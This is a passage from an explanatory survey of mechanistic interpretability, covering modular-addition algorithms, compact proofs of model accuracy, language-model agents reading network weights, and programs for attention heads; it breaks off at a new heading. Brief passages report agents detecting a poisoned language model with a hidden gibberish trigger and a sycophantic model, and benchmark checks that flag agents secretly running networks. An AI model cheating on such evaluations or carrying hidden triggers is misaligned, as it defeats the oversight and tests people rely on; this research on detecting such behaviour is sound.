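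A modulus of 12 illustrates the exact theorem. On the circle with k = 4, numbers that are 3 apart land on the same point, so every answer with the right remainder after division by 3 gets the highest score. The circle with k = 3 does the same for division by 4. For 9 + 5 = 14, both remainders are 2. The highest score goes to 2, 5, 8 and 11 on the first circle and to 2, 6 and 10 on the second, so only 2 gets the highest score on both.

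Since 113 is prime, no circle sorts the answers exactly like this, but some come close. With k = 38, numbers that are 3 apart land on almost the same point, because 38 × 3 = 114, one more than 113. McCracken and colleagues claim that neurons in both kinds of network respond to such approximate groups, and that the network combines several groupings until one answer stands out.

Causal abstraction allows both levels of description to be correct. In the one-circle examples, we could replace the network's internal result for 9 + 5 with its result for 1 + 1. A program that only computes the sum predicts that the answer will still be 2, which is right for both algorithms. A program that also describes the scores must specify the algorithm, because the score for 2 stays the same under the Clock but rises from 0.5 to 1 under the Pizza.

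The Pizza description is needed to explain why a network is unsure about nearly opposite numbers. The shared algorithm is more useful for explaining why differently built networks all learn to add. It applies to more networks because it makes fewer claims about each one, but removing still more claims would eventually leave only "the network adds", which explains nothing.

### Comparing two networks without naming the program

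Sun and Toneva test whether two networks run the same program without choosing a description of it. Their test, Congruity, starts with each network's circuit for the task and changes components outside it to produce variants that should still run the same program. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn one into the other with little error. If the two networks run the same program, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

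Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on compiled networks, then applied it to language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the task with John and Mary. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies of the circuits had found the same division. If the result holds, researchers could study Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B, which has about 17 times as many parameters.

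Models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, so their activations might be similar for reasons unrelated to this task. Sun and Toneva can't explain why two of the smaller Pythia models scored higher than expected when paired with GPT-2 models. The test also requires a circuit for each network, so a researcher still has to do part of the usual work before comparing the networks.

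They also compared how GPT-2 predicts text with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all words and punctuation marks. It was significantly higher for full stops, other sentence endings and closing brackets, but no higher for articles and prepositions. This suggests that GPT-2 uses some of the same grammatical processing for both tasks, though it doesn't show what that processing is. According to their theory, so many different networks can implement a very abstract program that similar activations are weak evidence that two networks share it.

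### What a proof can cover

Unless the problem is tiny, all these tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs or interventions. A proof can cover every case, but it matters whether the proof is about the program or the network.

The Dafny proof by Michaud and colleagues is about the extracted program, not the network. They translated their extracted adder from Python into Dafny and annotated it with conditions to check. The main condition is that the carry variable holds the carry from the previous column at the start of each column. Dafny confirmed that every pass through the loop preserves this condition, and that the result equals its built-in addition for any two ten-bit numbers. The proof would be just as valid if MIPS had extracted a program that adds correctly but isn't the one the network runs.

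For inputs this short, a computer could also prove things about the network by running it on all of the million or so pairs of ten-bit numbers. This brute-force approach soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of the network to shorten such proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layers, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

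The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the input is 21, 20, 10, 5, the number 21 gets about 77% of the attention and 20 gets nearly all the rest, so 21 receives the highest output score.

Each proof consists of a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy, and a mathematical argument that this bound is valid whichever weights are used. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Wherever the calculation skips details of the network, it must use the worst case for accuracy, whereas an ordinary ablation might replace an unexplained part with its average value.

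The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. The next proof checks only simpler sequences, made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other. To cover 21, 20, 10, 5, it checks sequences such as 21, 20, 20, 5 and 21, 10, 10, 5. It shows that if neither 20 nor 10 can change the network's answer from 21 on its own, no mixture of them can. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number being read.

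| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | about 2³⁰ |
| Simpler sequences | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% | about 2¹⁴ |
| Attention treated as mostly a matter of size | about 2²¹ | 70.2% | about 2¹³ |
| Shortest calculations for attention and the direct path | about 2²¹ | 28.3% | about 2¹³ |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points.

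### Proof length as a measure of understanding

The last column in the table counts how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the structure that the proof assumes. Someone who understood nothing about the network would need 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. They couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, which they attribute partly to not understanding how the network's matrices carry it out.

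A short proof is easy to get if the guarantee can be useless. "Accuracy is at least 0%" needs no calculation at all. One therefore has to look at length and guaranteed accuracy together. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this reason as a way to grade explanations found by any other method, with the guarantee measuring accuracy and the length measuring simplicity. (Surprise accounting, a related proposal, counts bits of information instead of steps in a proof.)

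Understanding the network can improve the guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose that for certain inputs, one part of a network adds 10 to a score and another part subtracts 10. They always cancel, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately has to allow for a total of −10. If we know which input feature both parts depend on, we can combine them before taking the worst case. A version of this trick raised the guarantee in the third row of the table from 34.9% to 70.2%.

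Gross and colleagues also compared networks using the same type of proof. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number. The guarantee tended to be higher for networks in which size had a more dominant effect on attention. In the type of proof where this trend was clearest, it explained about 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks (R² = 0.41), so the guarantee is a noisy measure of how well an interpretation fits.

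A guarantee may also be low because the proof overestimates errors that are harmless in practice. Attention in these networks depends on a product of several matrices, and replacing that product with a single pattern causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors fail to add up, which would make compact proofs difficult for networks with many layers. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

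## Can language-model agents read a program from weights?

Gross and colleagues had to understand their networks before they could shorten the proofs, and Thurnherr and Riesen had to train a special network to decompile transformers. In autumn 2026, several researchers tried giving a network's weights to a general-purpose language model instead.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began this work with a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, on 2 November 2026. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) defines weight-space programming as a language model directly reading and writing a network's weights, guided by a description in ordinary language instead of gradient descent.

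Takehi and colleagues printed the weights of small networks as text, with one line per input unit, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one experiment, Astra saw four networks trained by reinforcement learning to play simple video games. It named all four games correctly without tools or a list of candidates. It could not tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic (trained to agree with the user), but it could once it could see their attention patterns. In other experiments, Astra repaired faulty networks and wrote new ones from scratch.

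Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and noted that most of the original ones had only one to four attempts. Naming the game a network plays is much easier than writing down how it plays. Other follow-up papers appeared within weeks. All of them are preprints or working notes without peer review.

### Reading a Breakout network

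In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) came closer to recovering a program. During a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute, they had language models translate a Breakout-playing network into Python. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The network takes a 10 × 10 grid with six kinds of object as input, has two hidden layers of 32 units each, and outputs one of six actions. Astra had written all 20,486 of the network's weights in a single reply, working from the game's source code.

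Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 decompiled the network separately. Each received the weights, the architecture, and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights in Python, but the instructions forbade them to run the network, any of its layers, or the game. Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. In outline, both found this strategy:

```
landing = column where the ball will come down, after any bounces
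if landing is left of the paddle: move left
if landing is right of the paddle: move right
```

Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the landing column, and the second layer moves the paddle. The network ignores the bricks.

Goworek and colleagues then compared each program's move with the network's move in 49,189 game states. Both programs matched the network every time. They averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network.

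This test compares only the chosen moves, not the scores behind them. An agent that knew the game might also have guessed a sensible strategy without reading the weights, but such a guess would not have reproduced the mistakes of weaker networks. The agents' programs for those networks, including one by Claude Opus 4.5 that scored only 1 point, matched every tested move. In another version of the experiment, the agents were told nothing about the game and still wrote programs that reproduced the outputs of Astra's network in every board situation. Their account of the units also matches the design that Astra described when it wrote the network. The researchers did not enforce the ban on running the network, but another agent later checked that nobody had broken it.

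### Why a written network is easier to read

The Breakout network was an easy case because a language model had written it. Goworek and colleagues compare its weights with those of Opus 5.5's network and of a network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method:

| Network | Share of weights in use | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
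| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

With 96% of the weights at zero, a reader has far fewer connections to follow. Large weights also help, because they make a smooth unit act like a switch. Kundu describes a network, edited by Claude, in which one unit computes tanh(1000·v) from a car's velocity v. At v = 0.005 the output is tanh(5), or 0.9999, and at v = −0.005 it is −0.9999, so "is the car moving right?" describes the unit almost perfectly. If the weight were 10, the outputs would be 0.05 and −0.05, and a program describing the unit would need the exact values.

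Astra's network is therefore more like a network compiled by Tracr than a trained one. Astra devised a strategy and encoded it in weights, so a short program was certain to exist, and the agents reversed the encoding. They did this without the hundreds of thousands of example programs that Thurnherr and Riesen needed, which is progress, but both results concern networks that started out as programs.

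Language models seem to write networks by compiling programs. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but the network it wrote scored 31. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, found a similar gap on 20 unpublished games, which no model could have memorised. The best networks solved 56% of episodes on new levels, while the four strongest models' Python programs solved 97–100%. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write networks to recognise handwritten digits, a task with no known short program. Astra's networks got 50% right, a trained network got 97%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit got 82%.

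Astra is unlikely to have written the Breakout network by recalling memorised weights. That network scored almost nothing on two altered versions of the game, one mirrored and one upside down, but the new networks Astra wrote for these versions averaged 515 points on both.

### What agents recover from trained networks

Goworek and colleagues repeated the naming experiment with the four trained game networks. Astra and Opus 5.5 were right every time, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. This shows that the models were using the weights, but they relied mostly on those of the first layer. Each input to these networks represents one kind of object in one grid cell, and the prompt identifies the kind. If an object never appears in a cell during training, the corresponding input is always zero, and gradient descent leaves its weights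 at their small starting values. The larger weights therefore form a map of where each object has been. A person can plot this map with a few lines of code and see Breakout's paddle as a row along the bottom.

To see whether Astra could read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player must walk to a mole and then choose "do nothing" to hit it. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but thought that stepping on a mole was enough to hit it. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost exactly, but it never noticed that the ship was firing and called the game Frogger. In the third game, "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra worked this out in one attempt in three, reasoning that these actions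 had to do something other than move the agent because it never left the middle row.

Kundu removed the spatial map by training networks on the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory instead of a grid. Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It correctly found the bytes that mattered most to each network, but often identified the game by recalling what those bytes hold in published memory maps. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but recalled no memory map that matched them, and it did not name the game in any of the five attempts.

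Claude's prior expectations had an even stronger effect on simple control tasks. Kundu padded four networks to the same shape, with 8 inputs and 4 actions, so that the shape would not reveal the task. This happens to be the standard shape for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, although only 7 of the 28 involved the LunarLander network.

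In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, without access to tools. Claude made similar errors on these networks, though it could do precise local arithmetic. It inferred that one network's training had stopped after about three updates, which is possible because the network stores running averages that start at known values. By default, PyTorch keeps 90% of the old average at each update, so 73% (0.9³) of the starting value remains after three updates.

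For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photographs, Claude noticed that the output weights separate classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 (the vehicles) from the rest (the animals). Ahmed then moved the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the same split at the new positions but used the names from the standard order, so it called output 2 "bird" when it was now "airplane". With shuffled weights, it still guessed CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence. Most of these results come from single attempts, and Ahmed found no evidence that Claude followed the computation through the middle layers.

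Agents did better at finding attention heads. Kundu trained three small transformers on Python code, English and romanised Japanese, and removed the parts that link the network to particular characters. Claude could analyse the remaining matrices in Python without running the network. It had to find the copying heads, which perform the second step of the list-copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted. In all 15 attempts, its answer included the head that did the most copying when Kundu ran the full network, though it often named weaker heads too. Claude multiplied the heads' matrices together to see what each head compares and copies, a known technique that the prompt didn't mention. It also had to name the training language, and it answered "English" all 15 times.

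Claude also explained why two trained control networks failed, with the help of the environment's source code and a recording of one episode. The first had to drive a car up a hill by swinging back and forth, but always pushed right. Claude traced this to a bias in the output layer. That explanation is effectively a complete program, `return right`, but about the simplest a network could have. The second controlled a hovering spacecraft, and Claude correctly said that the network held vertical speed at zero and barely reacted to height. To fix it, Claude disconnected the learned units and built in a standard landing routine from memory, which required little understanding of the old network.

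Agents can sometimes detect that something is wrong with a language model without finding out what it is. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two 190-million-parameter models, one of them trained to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra could read the files but not run any code. It never found the keyword, but it picked the right model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout training. When they came at the end, it picked the right model in 7 of 10 attempts, which could be luck.

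In Kundu's version of the sycophancy test, which used only three pairs of models, Claude could use Python and had access to the vocabulary. From the weights alone, it picked the sycophantic model in all six attempts, but none of the attention heads it named passed a check for attending to the user's suggestion. When it had a tool that showed attention patterns, all the heads it named passed.

No agent in these experiments wrote a program equivalent to a trained network, except for the network that always pushed right. *Weight Oracles* (2026) instead fine-tunes a language model to predict a tiny transformer's output from its weights and input. Ahmed cites accuracies of up to 99%, with some of the calculation done in code. This shows that the language model can simulate the transformer, but doesn't show that it can write a short program equivalent to it.

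### WeightBench

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested five language models on 42 tasks in five tracks. The networks range from controllers with 2,000 parameters to language models with 7 billion. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Track (number of tasks) | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read weights (10) | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
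| Fix a network (13) | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 |
| Recognise impossible edits (5) | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Write a network (6) | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
| Compress without data (8) | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| Average of the tracks | 0.402 | 0.466 | 0.535 | 0.215 | – |

GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt four of the repair tasks. On the 38 tasks that all five models attempted, it averaged 0.568 and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.546.

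The strongest models are good at reading small networks and writing them from scratch. They mostly fail at repairing language models without damaging other abilities, and at compressing networks without data. In the third track, an agent has to decide whether a fault is hiding an ability that an edit could bring out, or the network never had it. The Claude models did about as well as random guessing on this task.

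The score is the gain on the task, reduced by penalties for side effects, large edits and heavy use of test runs. A repair that achieves 60% of the possible improvement but lowers performance on other abilities by 10% scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 before the smaller penalties. In the reading track the agent changes nothing, so its score is essentially its accuracy.

Only the reading track measures what an agent can learn from existing weights without having to change them, so the overall average is a poor guide to this ability. Its tasks include naming a network's training environment, finding copying heads, and identifying the concept taught by a round of fine-tuning. Agents may calculate with the weights but not run the network. GPT-6.1-sol's score of 0.928 is impressive, but the answers are names, locations and concepts, so a model could score well here and still be unable to write a program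 that reproduces a trained network.

Marasini and colleagues took more care than most to prevent cheating. They generate networks from fresh random seeds and scramble their internal coordinates without changing what they compute, so agents gain nothing by remembering a particular weight's position. Their software also checks whether agents secretly run the network or use gradient descent. In a trial with 29 scripted ways of cheating, it flagged 28, and the sandbox blocked the remaining one. Suspicious runs score zero until a person reviews them. The published results include 11 unreviewed suspicious runs out of 77 for Opus 5.5 and 7 out of 38 for GPT-6.1-sol, so the true scores may be higher.

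### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short description captures a network. Claude agents first wrote small transformers for 17 tasks by setting the weights in code, without training. Opus 5.5 then described the best network for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session of Opus 5.5 built a new network from only the description and the task. The researchers compared the two networks on examples the agents had not seen.

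Thirteen of the tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting, multiplication and finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For the last of these, the agent used an old method that repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). Starting from 12 and 18, this gives

(12, 18) → (6, 12) → (6, 6) → (0, 6) → (6, 0)

and the answer is 6. Three ReLU units are enough for each step: ReLU(A), ReLU(A − B) and ReLU(B − A). The network repeats the step 1,000 times, which is just enough for 999 and 1. For 2,000 and 1, it would stop at (1000, 1), long before reaching the answer.

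Every rebuilt network for the algorithmic tasks was 100% accurate, but the agents had already solved the same tasks without descriptions, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of what the descriptions conveyed. The descriptions must still have conveyed a particular compact design, because the rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while networks built without a description had about 2,000 times as many.

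The other four tasks involved language, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The rebuilt networks lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average. Their predictions correlated at 0.74 with those of the originals, compared with 0.51 for networks built without a description. The best network for judging reviews contains 1,515 hand-written word patterns, reverses positive evidence that follows a word like "not", and adds up all the evidence. A 200-word description can explain this design but cannot list 1,515 patterns, so the new session has to supply most of them from its own knowledge of English. The algorithmic networks are small enough to avoid this problem. The smallest fully accurate ones had a median of 166 parameters, compared with around 190,000 for the language networks.

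The test therefore measures how much a capable reader can reconstruct from a short text, which depends on what the reader already knows. For example, "Use the subtractive Euclidean algorithm" is enough for a reader who knows the method. The test compares only outputs and sizes, not internal steps. To check that the agents had not fitted the weights to the data, Mehta and colleagues reran the weight-setting code on altered data and got the same weights. But like the Breakout network, all of these transformers were designed by a language model, and a network trained by gradient descent may have no accurate 200-word description.

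## How much of a large language model can be written as code?

An ordinary large language model learned its computation from data, unlike most of the networks in the previous section, and nobody has fully rewritten one as code. Researchers have instead tried to describe single parts exactly, such as neurons and attention heads, or single skills, such as adding two numbers.

### Formulas for neurons and features

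*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) treats describing a neuron as a small program synthesis problem. For a neuron in an image network, the method marks where in each image the neuron is active and compares these areas with areas that show known concepts, such as "cat" or "car". A description is a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as (cat OR car) AND white. The formula's score, intersection over union, is the area that both the neuron and the formula cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

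Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels. Cats cover 60 pixels, 50 of them in the active area, so "cat" scores 50/110, or 0.45. If cars cover another 40 pixels, 30 of them in the active area, "cat OR car" scores 80/120, or 0.67.

Trying every formula in this setting would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, according to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025). Mu and Andreas used beam search, which repeatedly extends the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten best results. It can miss the best formula, for instance when one of that formula's concepts scores badly alone and drops out early. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the formulas also fit only a neuron's highest activations. They group a neuron's activations into several ranges and look for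 a formula for each.

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced the usual English labels for features with a small formal language. It resembles regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text:

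| Expression | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| `[:field color:]` | words for colours, such as "red" and "blue" |
| `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party", but not in "green apple" |
| `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | a time followed by "p.m." |

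Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe features of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, in this language and in ordinary English. The expressions were about as accurate as the English descriptions and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two English methods. When GPT-4o-mini saw different samples of text that activated the same feature, it produced identical expressions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the English methods.

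In one study, 24 AI experts read descriptions of features and, for each, wrote phrases that should activate the feature and one that narrowly should not. They did as well or better with the expressions than with English descriptions for 9 of 12 features. One English description of a feature for "expected to" added that the phrase indicates anticipation, which misled a participant into thinking that a sentence about the phrase itself would not activate the feature. Short expressions could mislead too. `[:field musician:]` described a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but the expression also seems to cover the word "guitarist".

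These expressions are more precise than labels, but a computer can't run most of them without help. A person or another language model has to decide, for example, which words belong to the field "color". The expressions also leave out how the network computes a feature from earlier layers, since they describe only the text that activates it.

### Python for attention heads

Hayes and colleagues wrote code that a computer can run. Each of their programs takes a sentence and returns a table of attention weights between its tokens (words or parts of words). Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *ViewLLM*, an earlier project page, give three examples. One of them amounts to:

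```
for each position i:
    later = positions after i that hold punctuation
    if there are any: attend to all of them equally
    otherwise: attend to i
```

In the sentence "Stop, she said.", the word "Stop" places half its attention on the comma and half on the full stop, while "she" places all of its attention on the full stop. This pattern is possible in BERT because every token can attend to the whole sentence. In GPT-2 and the Llama models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

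To write such programs automatically, Hayes and colleagues ran BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. For each head, they kept the strongest 2.5% of attention weights and listed the token pairs in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a Python function to reproduce the pattern. They scored the function, showed the language model the sentences on which the function did best and worst, and asked for one revision. Whichever version did better on new sentences became the head's program. Producing programs for all 1,664 heads in the four models cost about $150.

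The score is a version of intersection over union for numbers between 0 and 1. If A is the head's real attention and B is the program's, then

overlap = sum of min(A, B) / sum of max(A, B)

where both sums run over all entries of the table. Take a two-token sentence in which the first token reads itself and the second gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to itself. A program that always attends to the first token compares with the head as follows:

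| Reads → is read | Head | Program | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first → first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| first → second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second → first | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| second → second | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The overlap is 1.7/2.3, or 74%. The program puts 1.7 of the 2 units of attention, or 85%, in the right place, so the score is stricter than it may look. Because every row adds up to one, a program that places a share m of the attention correctly scores m/(2 − m). A score of 70% means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place.

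For each head, Hayes and colleagues also tried all the programs written for other heads in the same model. The best program was one written for a different head for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. A head's own program had an average overlap of only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. Claude therefore didn't describe individual heads very well, especially in TinyLlama, but it wrote enough general patterns that one of them usually fitted.

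Using the best program for each head, Hayes and colleagues report a mean overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B in the main text. An appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two, and the abstract gives a median of at most 70% for the three models. Llama-3B can have a mean of 79% and a median of 70% only if the better half of its heads averages at least 88%, but the appendix describes its scores as "generally moderate". A typical overlap of 60 to 70% therefore seems a safer estimate than 79%. BERT's heads were harder to fit, which the researchers attribute to its processing of text in both directions.

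### Putting the programs into the model

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads with their programs, starting with those that had the highest overlap, and measured perplexity on TinyStories. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. When they replaced 25% of the heads, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, which would take a perplexity of 10 to 11.6. They plot the three models separately but give only the average as a number.

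For comparison with the 16% figure, giving heads programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical pattern for a head that attends to the first token, raised perplexity by more than 1,000% by the time the first 5–10% of heads had been replaced. The choice of program therefore matters a great deal. However, deleting heads did far less damage than giving them wrong programs, presumably because a head that reads from the wrong places adds misleading information.

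Deletion is therefore the harder baseline, and the programs did not always beat it. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, the two methods gave indistinguishable results until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Many heads attend mainly to the first token of a text. Hayes and colleagues think the heads that programs fit best are mostly of this kind and contribute almost nothing to the output. "Attend to the first token" is an accurate program for such a head, but successfully replacing it gives little evidence about the rest of the model.

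They also tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks about science and common sense. Replacing up to 30–40% of heads with programs did not significantly reduce accuracy, and they conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, because deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Below those levels, the benchmark results can't show that the programs do the heads' job.

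Even a perfect set of programs would cover only part of the model. Hayes and colleagues replaced only the attention weights, which determine where a head reads, and not the separate matrices that determine what it copies. In GPT-2 small, the query and key matrices that produce these weights hold about 14 million of the model's 124 million parameters, or 11%. Most of the rest are in the feed-forward layers and the token embeddings, for which there are no programs.

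The programs also take the text itself as input, whereas a real head takes what earlier layers have computed. A head may attend from a verb to its subject because earlier heads have computed the sentence's grammatical structure. The Python version can get the same information from spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard parsers are themselves trained neural networks. Such a program may predict the attention well in three lines, but most of the computation happens inside the parser. Unlike the D-RASP programs for small transformers, it also doesn't describe how the heads work together.

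### Does a language model have an algorithm for addition?

The other approach is to choose a skill and look for the algorithm the model uses for it. Addition is an obvious candidate, since people know several short programs for it.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

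They found that the models store a number as a position on several circles plus a position on a straight line. One circle and a line make a helix, like a spiral staircase, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, meaning that the position repeats after that many steps. For a number a, the activations are approximately

h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

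where C is a matrix fitted to the model. On this account, the models add by combining angles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. For 37 + 25, the angles are:

| Period | 37 | 25 | Sum of the angles | Angle of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360° = 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432° = 72° | 72° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | 223.2° |

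The numbers 62 and 63 are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but 36° apart on the circle with period 10. All four circles give 62 and 162 the same angles, so only the straight line distinguishes them.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran interchange interventions. For example, they ran a model on 12 + 25, replaced the activations at the first number with the fitted helix for 37, and measured how much the score for 62 rose. They compared this with the effect of pasting in other values. The table shows the rise for GPT-J at the best layer:

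| What they pasted in | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real activations | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| The nine directions with the most variation | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

The helix has nine components, so the third row is a fair comparison. The helix achieved 86% of the full effect for addition, more than the nine directions did, but it did worse than them for multiplication by 1.5, so the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no effect, which suggests that the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything.

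Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, move the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14–18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 turn that helix into the answer. At some layers, the nine-component helix for a + b described the last token's activations better than the 27 directions with the most variation.

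"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" treats the helix for the sum as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. But that helix only represents the answer, and different operations could produce it. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both add numbers on circles but combine them differently. A large table of sums could also output its answers as a helix.

The errors are also hard to explain. GPT-J gets almost 2,000 of the 10,000 sums wrong, but an algorithm that adds angles exactly would get none wrong. Imprecise circles might account for these errors, but the pasting experiments used only sums the model got right, so they didn't test this explanation.

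In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that individual neurons carry out, rather than with a single algorithm. For 37 + 25, one neuron might favour results from 60 to 69 and another might favour results ending in 2. Together they would single out 62, though neither computes the sum.

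They classify one neuron in layer 30, for example, as favouring results from 4 to 6 and results that match the pattern 005. It raises the scores of 5, 005 and 05 the most, followed by 948 and 891. The last two have no obvious connection with either rule, so the classification simplifies what this neuron does.

The two accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest, and both teams could be right about much of what they measured. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe how the models represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons do with them. For example, a neuron that responds to results ending in 2 could get this information from the circle with period 10, and one that responds to results in the sixties could use the line and the circle with period 100.

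The two explanations of how models add still lead to different programs. If the models add angles, a few lines of code cover every sum, but if they rely on separate rules, the code is a long list of conditions, like the 300-line sorting program that Friedman and colleagues extracted.

An intervention could help show whether the model uses one operation for all sums or separate rules for different sums. We could rotate one input's circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 by the angles that represent adding one. If the model uses one operation, the last digit of every answer should go up by one. If it uses separate rules, the effect should vary from sum to sum, and removing a single neuron should damage only the sums to which its rule applies.

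### Counting characters along a curve

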